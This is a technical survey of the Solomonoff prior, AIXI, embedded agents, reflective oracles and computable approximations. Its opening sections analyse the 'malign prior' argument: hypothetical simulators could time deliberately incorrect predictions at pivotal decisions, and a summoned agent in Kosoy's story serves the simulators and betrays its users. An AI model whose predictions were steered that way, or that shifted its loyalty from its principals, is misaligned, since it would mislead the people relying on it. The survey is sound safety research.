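*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument with an analogy from programming. In a hypothetical version of Python, the programmer must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost any long program in the new language is therefore to type exec with its letters repeated and put ordinary Python in the quotation marks. If the new language had security features that Python lacks, these programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest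 description of someone's data may describe another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

To estimate how short such a description could be, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Programmers who compete to write short code have expressed the rule in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. With the 6-byte version of the Game of Life rule, the total is about 16 bytes, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, since nobody knows whether intelligence would evolve from such a small one.

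A program that predicts correctly and then goes wrong must be longer than one that is always right if the switch is written into its code. Xu argues, however, that the simulators' program contains only their physics, their starting conditions and a reading rule. The simulators themselves decide to deviate, so the deviation does not make the program longer.

### Which bits decide the comparison

A short program isn't enough to give the simulators influence. It must also be about as short as the best program that predicts the same data without them. This rival, the direct hypothesis, simulates the user's own universe and reads the data from her camera, say. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, which Wyeth published in 2025, quotes an accounting by Dai that divides its length into three parts:

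K(laws) + K(initial conditions | laws) + K(pointer | laws and initial conditions),

where K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program for a when b is given. The pointer specifies where in the universe the data are. The simulators' hypothesis needs the same three parts for their own universe, with a pointer to the place where they write. It also needs a few extra bits for what they have to decide or guess.

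The numbers in this table are invented:

| Bits needed for | Direct hypothesis | Simulators, easy place to find | Simulators, hard place to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Initial conditions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pointer to where the program reads | 250 | 60 | 240 |
| Simulators interfere and guess the right place | none | 30 | 30 |
| Simulators choose this user's data | none | 40 | 40 |
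| Total | 750 | 630 | 810 |

The simulators' hypothesis has 2^120 times the weight of the direct one in the third column, but only about a quintillionth of its weight in the last. The laws and initial conditions cancel out because both universes are equally simple, much as Dai assumes. If the simulators' laws took 200 more bits, their hypothesis would have less weight than the direct one even if the place where they write were easy to specify. When the universes are equally simple, the simulators' hypothesis has more weight only if it takes more bits to find one particular camera than to find a place where simulators would write and account for their choices.

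The simulators can choose a user with fewer bits if they ignore most users. They have no reason to imitate data that lead to no important decision, or data that someone predicts with a reference machine on which the simulators' universe is complex. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these restrictions save the simulators 30 to 40 bits. The choice of machine therefore helps to determine which simulators have the most influence.

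Dai also imagines simulators who run a trillion copies of the user's world, and argues that each copy has about as much weight as the original. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that a trillion copies would not have a trillion times the weight of one, because a program has to specify which copy it reads from. Picking out one of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides each copy's weight by about a trillion. Extra copies add to the total weight only if they make it easier to find one of them.

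### Errors that the regret bound allows

M's total log loss exceeds that of the direct hypothesis by at most 750 bits, the length of that hypothesis. Suppose the third column is right, the user's universe is deterministic, and no other hypotheses matter. The direct hypothesis and the simulators' hypothesis both predict every bit perfectly until the simulators deviate. At that step M assigns the correct bit a probability of about 2^(−120), a log loss of about 120 bits. The correct bit refutes the simulators' hypothesis, and M predicts correctly from then on.

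The squared error on this bit is at most 1, well within the bound of about 260, but the simulators chose the bit because it mattered most. Other simulators might deviate at other decisions. A limit of 750 bits allows about 75 occasions on which M gives the truth a probability of only one in a thousand.

In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant claimed that such error bounds are enough to show that a predictor has no goals of its own. Another replied that programs with goals can "time their deliberately-incorrect predictions carefully", and offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bounds could rule out such programs. The second commenter is right, because the bound limits only the total loss.

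Wyeth argues that the danger should decline with time. Under M, a long run of 0s is most likely to end at a moment with a short description, and Wyeth thinks that the pivotal moments at which simulators would interfere have short descriptions too. Such moments become rare in a long history. A user who has passed many of them without interference should eventually conclude that she isn't in a simulation of this kind. But complexity grows so slowly with time that she might have to worry about simulators for many years.

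Dai expects the simulators to keep up, because they could end each simulation soon after interfering and use the computer for a new one, starting from a copy in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Wyeth answers that a complete hypothesis would then also have to specify the moment of interference, which would make it longer.

### What the simulators can know

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the simulators live in computable universes, so they can't calculate M, which is uncomputable, or simulate anyone who does. They can only study a computable substitute for M, and presentations of the argument don't explain why influence over the substitute would carry over to M.

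A substitute that resembles M would also have to run many universes, including the simulators' own. To simulate someone who uses it, the simulators would therefore have to simulate themselves, and a simulation of one's own universe always runs behind the original. By the time they saw the user's program read a bit from their universe, it would be too late to change that bit. Nostalgebraist allows that they might work out the user's future without simulating it, but they would then have to forecast events in the user's world over an extremely long period.

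A commenter on nostalgebraist's post compares the simulators to one of ten experts who advise a government. The expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit that method, without building a copy of the government and hiring ten more experts. Another commenter suggests approximating M from below, but nostalgebraist doubts that this helps much when the size of the error is unknown.

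How much this objection matters depends on whether the user has relied on M before. If she first consults M at the important decision, her earlier data don't depend on M, and a computable simulation can reproduce them. If M's predictions have shaped her world for decades, the simulators need to know those predictions, because an error of one bit in the copied data would refute their hypothesis before the decision.

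The simulators also can't observe which part of their universe the program prints. For every program that prints a 1 when a cell is on, another of about the same length produces the same universe but prints a 0. However, the simulators don't need to know which program is running. They can write for one of the two, and the other will print the user's data with every bit reversed and lose its weight at once. The simulators lose about one bit to this ambiguity, and so does the direct hypothesis, because a program can read the user's camera in either way. The simulators can also write in many places at once.

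Another difficulty is that the shortest reading rules probably begin at the first moment of the universe, long before anyone could control what they read. Xu replies that the direct hypothesis has the same problem, since the user's data also begin late. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so a program can specify a late start without becoming much longer. According to Wyeth, Demski noticed that pointers to very late times may still be too complex, so the argument probably requires intelligent life to evolve fairly quickly.

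### Rival simulators

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision in different directions, their efforts might cancel out, and each could foresee this and decide not to try. Xu doubts that they would be so evenly matched, because the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a given decision may have more weight than all the others together. Even if a hundred civilisations were equally matched, they could agree that each would act with a probability of 1 per cent. Each would then get a hundredth of the resources at stake on average, which might still justify the effort if those resources were vast.

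Wyeth thinks such an agreement would be hard to reach. The civilisations can't communicate, so each would have to predict the others by reasoning about them, and civilisations in computable universes may be unable to do this reliably. A commenter replies that simulators might share some aims even without an agreement, and so push predictions in the same direction.

Perhaps no civilisation would think the effort worthwhile. Xu concedes that simulating other universes might use resources that a civilisation would rather use at home, but he expects the amount needed to be largely fixed, so that influencing each additional user takes little more. Wyeth suspects that caring about what happens in other mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake. If he is right, advanced civilisations might avoid making it. The argument needs only a few that do care, although each further requirement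 adds bits.

### The cost of finding the user

Wyeth used to reject the whole argument because the simulators' hypothesis seemed to include the direct one, since it had to describe the simulators' universe and then also locate the user's planet. Conversations at a conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, changed his mind. Nothing in M favours the assumption that the data come from something that makes predictions. The sequence could equally record conditions inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the direct hypothesis needs bits to pick out a camera attached to a thinking robot. The simulators are interested only in decision-makers, so their hypothesis does not have to specify most of this information separately.

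The direct hypothesis might be able to use the same shortcut. A program could simulate the user's universe, search it for someone who uses M to make an important decision, and print that person's data, instead of specifying the camera's position. Suppose the search rule takes 50 bits and choosing this user takes 40. The pointer in the table then shrinks from 250 bits to 90, and the total falls to 590, 40 bits below the simulators' best figure.

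Defenders of the argument expect a search rule to take many bits to specify, because it must define an important decision in code, whereas the simulators can use their own judgement. Wyeth thinks the difference can't be large. If intelligent life spreads through a universe with simple laws, intelligence must have a fairly short description once those laws are given. He isn't sure whether the search rule or the simulators would need fewer bits.

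Wyeth now considers the argument not obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because too many conditions would have to hold at once, and even then the simulators wouldn't start with a large advantage. He compares the argument to a proof of God's existence for someone who believes that mind and matter are separate. Such a person might be surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock. A creator interested in thinking beings would explain this, so the person should try to find out what the creator wants.

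### Other reasoners

The argument may not depend on M in particular. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, calls the part about Solomonoff induction "not particularly load-bearing". He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle that must predict whether humanity's president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with aliens. By any normal calculation the answer is yes. But the oracle knows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about simulations, and wonders whether it is in one. If it concludes that it probably is, its answer depends on what the simulators will do next.

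Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar case in a review of Xu's post. In her story, wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. It soon understands that world's laws, but still wonders why it is itself and not a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Its best explanation is that simulators in a simpler universe have chosen to simulate its point of view, so it decides to serve them instead of the wizards. Kosoy thinks any reasoner could go wrong like this if it prefers simple explanations, is clever enough to study other possible universes, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Limits on computing time wouldn't necessarily protect it, because it can reason about a universe without simulating it in detail.

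A commenter on the review couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any such argument, and expected people to stay loyal to whoever was in front of them. Kosoy replied that the kind of reasoner she describes would find the simulators' hypothesis astronomically more probable than the true one, because it explains many bits that the true one does not.

Perhaps an agent could refuse to do what simulators want, and simulators who could foresee this would have no reason to simulate the agent. Comments on Wyeth's post discuss this idea at length. The main reply is that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision rule, and those beliefs come from the prior. An agent that uses M receives a single probability for the next bit and cannot tell from that number how much of it comes from simulators.

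### M as a standard of rational belief

Someone who regards M as the standard of rational belief could accept the argument and still keep M as the standard. On this view, if the simplest explanation of the data is that simulators wrote them, a rational person should believe it, and it would be wrong to call this an attack. Wyeth once held this view but gave it up because the user knows something that M leaves out. Whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe, so the user's data must come from somewhere near a predictor.

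M can't include a hypothesis that describes the user consulting M, because no program can calculate M's predictions. It can include universes with computable predictors, but it gives them no extra weight as the source of the data. In the invented example, a short way of referring to decision-makers gained the direct hypothesis 160 bits, enough to reverse the result. So if M's weights do favour simulators, the user can have good reason to disagree with M.

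Choosing a smaller class of hypotheses, such as the computable measures in the mixture C, wouldn't solve the problem, because the simulators' universes are computable. Different weights might reduce the simulators' influence without affecting the dominance property. Xu suggests letting precise details of history determine the reference machine, so that simulators would struggle to predict which version of the prior to target. Kosoy doubts that changing the prior is enough, and thinks a robust solution probably requires hypotheses that describe the agent as part of the world.

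## Agents whose environment contains other agents or themselves

AIXI's guarantees hold only in environments that have positive weight in its prior, and an environment that contains a second AIXI, or the hardware that runs the first, may have none. The prior covers only lower semicomputable environments, and AIXI's exact best action may not even be limit computable.

### The player and the game

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Critics conclude that a program that approximated AIXI directly would not avoid dropping an anvil on its own computer.

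Wyeth accepts the description but thinks small changes to AIXI might be enough. People believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from the physical world, and evolution seems to have kept them from destroying themselves partly by making them feel pain. AIXI could also learn that the environment interferes with its actions if it saw its limbs fail to carry them out. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012 and modelled the agent as a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

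Pain does nothing to help an agent predict another agent that is trying to predict it.

### The grain-of-truth problem

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at every step. The first gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the second gets it if they differ. Suppose each player is a Bayesian who gives a positive weight to each policy in a class that the other might follow, and plays the best response to the mixture.

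In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that the first player's best response may not be in the second player's class of policies. If the second player adds it, his mixture changes and so does his own best response, which may now be missing from the first player's class. If she adds that policy, her best response changes too, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class that already contains the best responses to mixtures over itself. The class of all computable policies fails because, by the diagonal argument, no computable mixture can dominate them all, and the best response to an uncomputable mixture need not be computable.

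The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 why such a class would be valuable. If Bayesian players of a repeated game give positive weight to each other's actual strategies, their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

One small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains a best response whatever weights a player gives to its members. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator earns 0. The policy gₜ cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A patient player who expects g₁₀ does best with g₉, which defects one step earlier. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that if tit-for-tat, which copies the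 other player's last move, is added to the class, the class no longer always contains a best response.

### Reflective oracles

Two programs can't predict each other by simulation if each has to wait for the other to finish. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a way round this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle, the idealised device behind AIQI's guarantee, follows these rules when it answers questions about programs:

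1. A program submits a machine T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T prints 1 on input x with a probability above p. T can flip coins and put its own questions to the oracle.
2. If T prints 1 with a probability above p, the oracle says yes.
3. If T prints 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the oracle says no.
4. In any other case, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

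If T always prints something, the fourth rule applies only when p is exactly the probability of a 1, but it applies more widely if T can run forever. For a machine that prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. Either answer is allowed for p from 0.3 to 0.5.

The random answers prevent a contradiction when, for example, a machine asks the oracle whether the machine itself will print 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle says.

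| Chance that the oracle says yes | Chance that the machine prints 1 | Answer that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | yes |

Only the third row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin flip.

A program can find another machine's probabilities by asking the oracle about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, to narrow down the point where the answers change from yes to no. For the machine that sometimes runs forever, this point could be 0.4. Programs that use the oracle would then treat the machine as if it printed 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. In this way the oracle turns every semimeasure into a proper measure, so no missing probability is left to interpret as death or ignorance.

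Leike and colleagues showed how to construct a reflective oracle, which the first proof that such oracles exist had not done. Their construction searches through tables of answers. A table at level k answers the first k questions in a fixed list, to a precision of 2^(−k). A program can test the table by running the relevant machines for k steps. If the table passes, the program looks for a table at the next level that refines it and also passes, and backtracks if there is none. Each level has finitely many tables, so the answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when, and the oracle is therefore limit-computable. It is also weaker than a halting oracle, because its random answers hide the information needed to decide whether programs halt.

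### A class that contains its own agents

Leike and colleagues take as hypotheses all the environments that a machine can produce using a single reflective oracle. These include every computable environment. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are all the environments.

A Bayesian mixture over this class belongs to the class, just as M belongs to the class that it mixes. The difference is that the agent that plans with the mixture can now be part of an environment in the class too. The main difficulty is ties. A program that compares two actions by computing their values more and more precisely will never finish if the values are equal. Instead, the agent asks the oracle about a machine that prints 1 with probability

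(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2.

If heads is worth 0.8 and tails 0.6, this probability is 0.6. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, gets the answer yes and plays heads. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

The best policy is therefore computable with the oracle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that any Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth, even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. This holds for every lower semicomputable prior with positive weights, so complexity weights are again only one option. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate than the original, because a program can approach its behaviour in the limit.

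### What players learn about each other

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended and corrected the earlier work. The 2016 paper had claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to these agents, but it hadn't constructed the class of strategies that the theorem requires. Wyeth and colleagues construct this class and prove that Bayesian players of a known repeated game come to play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. This is surprising because a Bayesian always has a best response that involves no randomness. The players' randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions about ties.

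Several theorems had made a result like this seem impossible. John Nachbar's theorem requires, roughly, that for each random policy in the class there is a deterministic one that takes only actions that the random policy takes with more than some fixed probability. The new class doesn't meet this condition, because it contains a policy that asks the oracle at step t what the t-th machine on a list would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on the list, so each eventually takes an action that this policy never takes.

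In Dean Foster and Peyton Young's theorem, a small random amount is added to each reward. Two actions therefore almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and leaves out games with arbitrary real-valued rewards. The oracle can also make two values exactly equal, because its answers about machines that never print are not fixed.

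If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth isn't enough to ensure that they play well. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third. Either could win every time by responding to the other's pattern, but neither tries, because their dogmatic priors make them expect that any other move would probably lead to hell.

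Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it keeps exploring. If all players use it over the reflective class, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing an ε-best response tends to 1. They don't need to know at the start that other players exist. They may still respond badly in situations that never arise, because they learn nothing about those.

The theorem for Thompson sampling requires the weights to add up to exactly 1 and to be computable to any precision with the oracle. Complexity weights normally add up to less than 1, so an agent sampling an environment from them would sometimes draw nothing. Wyeth and colleagues don't know whether the oracle could fix this. It can complete each weight separately, but the results might not add up to 1.

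The players must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. There are many reflective oracles, and for any measure there is one that makes it computable. The choice of oracle therefore affects which hypotheses the agent can consider, whereas the choice of reference machine for M affects only the weights. The choice of oracle matters less when the agent's environment doesn't use one, because every reflective oracle gives a class that includes all computable environments.

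### Treating actions as data

The simplest way to put an agent inside its own model without an oracle is to write its actions and percepts as one sequence and predict the whole sequence with M. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Joint AIXI reweights hypotheses by how well they predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose two universes are equally probable. In the good one every reward is 1, and in the bad one every reward is 0, whatever the agent does. The program for the good universe assigns probability 0.9 to the agent going left, and the program for the bad one assigns it 0.1. AIXI takes its actions as given and values left and right equally, at 1/2. Joint AIXI calculates that if it goes left, it is in the good universe with probability 0.9, so it goes left. Joint AIXI follows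 evidential decision theory because it treats its own choice as evidence about the world. AIXI follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects.

Wyeth and Hutter consider joint AIXI in an environment where each percept repeats the action before it. They use the theorem mentioned earlier that M can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence copies the previous one. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to all the percepts so far tends to zero. AIXI's mixture always gives those percepts a probability at least as large as the weight of the copying environment, so joint AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's.

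This doesn't prove that joint AIXI behaves badly, because in the proof an adversary picks the actions, and the agent's own policy might never produce the harmful sequence. Normalising M also removes the failure in deterministic environments. The normalised mixture learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, provided that the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open. Whether joint AIXI learns to act well in ordinary environments is also open.

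A reflective oracle would remove the need to consider an adversary, because the agent's hypotheses would then include its own policy.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching through all possible futures. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that instead predicts its own later actions. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. For each action available now, it calculates the reward it expects if the policy mixture chooses all its later actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward and updates both mixtures.

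Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 0.5, or go right and then choose between rewards of 1 and 0. AIXI values going right at 1, because it plans to make the better second choice. If Self-AIXI predicts that it will choose correctly with probability 0.4, it values going right at only 0.4 and goes left. It then never sees what it would have done at the second choice.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's policy is in the class of policies the agent considers, which is another grain-of-truth condition. The 2023 paper doesn't construct such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues do, using a reflective oracle. The proof also requires the policy to be "reasonable off-policy". According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that this technical condition holds for any combination of policies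 and environments.

### Universes with similar agents

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it can't infer anything from its own choice about what other agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by defining a hypothesis as a universe that generates the agent's actions and percepts together. An agent can then reason that, in their words, "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations".

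In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does. But an evidential agent that believes the other player will make the same choice with probability q expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 4(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 2/3. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself, since q is then 1.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. Arbitrary positive weights would not guarantee this. Suppose the environment takes 50 bits to describe, each policy takes 100 bits, and an instruction to reuse the first policy takes 10. A universe with two copies of one policy then takes 160 bits, and a universe with two unrelated policies takes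 250, so the first has 2^90 times the weight of any one universe of the second kind. But there could be as many as 2^100 universes of the second kind, so the agent may initially consider a copy about a thousand times less probable than an unrelated policy. If the other player then keeps making the same choices as the agent, this rules out the unrelated policies that would have chosen differently, and a copy becomes more probable.

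Meulemans and colleagues prove that if these agents have a grain of truth, they approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it expects others to defect if it defects gets no evidence about whether they would. Reaching the stronger embedded equilibrium, which uses the true correlations, requires additional conditions.

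The Reflective Universal Inductor is an alternative to reflective oracles for providing the grain of truth. It is a predictor that can consistently consider universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and it has been proved to exist. Like a reflective oracle, it lets agents predict one another by giving them all the same idealised device.

### Two responses to a missing hypothesis

Wyeth wants the theory of AIXI to become the central paradigm of agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of agents that could help make advanced AI safe. Most groups in this field have built their own mathematical tools, and he worries that their results don't build on one another. He would like critics to state AIXI's flaws as theorems, as complexity theorists do with the obstacles in their own field.

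The advantage of this approach is precision. For Joint AIXI, it turned an informal belief that the agent must fail into theorems and open questions. The guarantees are also strong when a grain of truth is available, because the agent learns the actual probabilities of what it will see. But someone must first construct a class that contains the truth, and so far this has required an idealised device that all the agents share. The theory also does not account for limits on computing time. Wyeth concedes that the original AIXI does not cover systems that improve their own code. He thinks reasoning about other agents' reasoning probably stops being useful after the first level or so, and hopes to prove this within the theory.

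Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism assumes instead that the world is too complicated for the agent to have a complete and correct hypothesis about it. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over the set. The true distribution only needs to be in one of the sets the agent considers. A set can describe one regularity, such as "each percept repeats the last action", and leave everything else open.

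In matching pennies, one such set allows the opponent to follow any strategy, as long as he can't predict the agent's coin flips. Any deterministic policy has a worst-case reward of 0, while choosing heads or tails at random guarantees an average of 1/2. The agent gets this average even against an opponent with far more computing power, and it needs neither a hypothesis that describes him nor an oracle shared with him.

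The guarantee is weaker in return. If the opponent always plays heads, a Bayesian whose hypothesis class includes that policy can learn to win almost every time, but this set guarantees only 1/2. To do better, the infra-Bayesian agent needs a narrower set that describes the opponent's habit, so the choice of hypotheses still matters. Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent too cautious if a set includes disasters that won't happen, and the agent can still learn only if its mistakes aren't permanent. Updating is also more complicated, because to keep to its original plan the agent must track the rewards it would have received if events had gone differently, which an ordinary Bayesian can ignore.

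Wyeth and Hutter's paper does not cover infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world. But they interpret missing probability as ignorance, which already involves sets of distributions. Those sets are limited, because a semimeasure leaves unspecified only what happens after a program stops producing output. Kosoy's hypotheses can leave any part of the world undescribed from the start, including the other agents in it.

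## Computable approximations of the universal prior

No program can calculate the universal prior's predictions or AIXI's actions. Defenders reply that both are standards for computable methods to approach. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this to the ideals of rationality in epistemology, which no real reasoner satisfies either. Such a standard is useful only if methods improve as they get nearer to it, and if we can tell which of two methods is nearer.

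### How close a program can come to AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable for any choice of universal machine in its prior. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then run an environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after its first deviation. AIXI would receive only rewards of 0 and learn to predict them, so the value it expects would fall towards 0. But this environment has positive prior weight, say 2^(−50), and the percepts are always consistent with it, so AIXI would always expect at least 2^(−50) from deviating. Eventually AIXI would expect more from deviating than from the action it chooses, but AIXI by definition maximises expected value, so this is a contradiction.

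Ties between actions are a further problem for a program that approximates AIXI in the limit. Reflective oracles resolve ties with random answers, but without such an oracle, a program comparing two equally good actions may never settle on one. An agent that only has to come within ε of the best value can avoid this by keeping its current choice until another action is clearly ahead.

The other problem comes from Hutter's original definition of value for an agent that lives forever, which counts rewards only in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action brings a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other brings a reward of, say, 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original definition favours the second action. The formula given earlier for AIXI favours the first because it adds up rewards as they arrive.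 It is also easier to approximate.

| Agent with an endless life | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | at most one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
| AIXI, counting only endless histories | not limit-computable on some machines | not limit-computable on some machines |

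The result that AIXI is not limit-computable applies to AIXI's original definition and to particular reference machines. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018) also gives a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike adapted BayesExp to build this agent because BayesExp itself relies on exactly optimal policies.

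None of these results gives an upper bound on how long the program must run before its choice is good. "Within ε of optimal" also means optimal according to the agent's own prior, so if that prior is dogmatic and ε is small, the approximate agent obeys the invented threat just as AIXI does.

### Charging for running time

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, is computable because slow programs count for less. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed a variant that divides each program's weight by the number of steps it needs to print x:

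S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p), over all minimal programs p for x.

A 20-bit program that takes a million steps has about the same weight as a 40-bit program that takes one.

The original weights add up to at most 1, so all the programs that need more than T steps contribute at most 1/T in total. Running every program for 1,000 steps therefore gives S(x) to within 0.001, which is far too coarse for long strings. A string of n random bits has a probability of roughly 2^(−n), so a useful estimate needs about 2^n steps. A program can read 2^n bits of input in that time, so trying every such program takes doubly exponential time.

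Some of M's guarantees survive in a weaker form. If a program of ℓ bits samples from a source ν and needs at most t(n) steps to print n bits, then

S(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) · ν(x) / t(n),

so the regret is at most ℓ + log₂ t(n) bits. For a 20-bit program and a million bits of data, the bounds are as follows:

| Steps needed for n bits | Bound on M's regret | Bound on the speed prior's regret |
|---|---|---|
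| n | 20 bits | 40 bits |
| n² | 20 bits | 60 bits |
| 2^n | 20 bits | about a million bits |

In the second row, the expected total squared error over the million predictions is at most about 21. The average error tends to zero as the data get longer, but the total may keep growing, so the proof that M's predictions converge with probability one does not apply here. Dominance also fails, because printing n bits takes at least n steps, and S therefore gives every n-bit string, even a string of 0s, a probability of at most 1/n.

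Putnam's argument shows why this prior must be slow to compute. His recipe produces a sequence on which S loses at least one bit per step, so after n bits its regret against the recipe is at least n. By the bound above, the recipe must then take at least 2^(n−ℓ) steps. The recipe does little more than calculate S's predictions, so calculating them must take exponential time, as it must for any prior with the same guarantee.

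Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, for any computable predictor, another that takes about as long to run can beat it by an unlimited amount, and that adding many such predictors to a mixture makes the mixture much slower.

### A small mixture that plays games

The first well-known attempt to build something like AIXI used a much smaller class of hypotheses than AIXI does. Veness, Ng and colleagues described the agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). Its hypotheses are prediction trees, which use the last few bits of the history to choose one of several biased coins for the next bit. A tree might use one coin when the history ends in 1, a second when it ends in 10 and a third when it ends in 00.

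Each node of a tree halves the tree's prior weight, except for nodes at the maximum depth, which leave it unchanged. There are 26 trees of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. The context-tree weighting algorithm computes the mixture over all of them exactly, with only one update per level for each new bit. To plan, the agent samples possible futures at random instead of comparing all of them.

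Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems such as tic-tac-toe, simplified poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. It learned to play several of these games well without being given the rules. Leike and Hutter cite this work among the "impressive applications" that AIXI has inspired.

The mixture has a good regret bound within its class. On a million bits of data, it loses at most about 91 bits more than a tree with eight coins and 15 nodes. Of these, 15 bits come from describing the tree and the rest from learning the coins' biases. But a tree that uses only the last 100 bits as context can't learn that a door opens after the thousandth press of a button, although a very short program can count to a thousand.

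MC-AIXI-CTW uses Bayes' rule and favours short descriptions, as AIXI does, but its model class leaves out nearly all of the environments in AIXI's. Its results are good evidence for combining Bayesian mixtures with search, but they don't show what a universal class would have added, because the agent didn't use one. Later work used neural networks, which can represent far more kinds of pattern than context trees can.

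### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks to imitate the universal prior directly:

1. Generate a random program and run it for a limited number of steps.
2. Ask the network for the probability of each symbol of the output, given the symbols before it.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its log loss, then repeat with another program.

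If the outputs have distribution P, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than P itself. In the example with three hypotheses, the sequences were all 1s, coin flips or 1010…, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A network trained on many such sequences has the lowest loss if it gives a second 1 a probability of 1/2 and a third 1 a probability of 5/6, which are the Bayesian predictions. It can learn these predictions without calculating posterior weights. When random programs generate the sequences, P is a version of M with a time limit.

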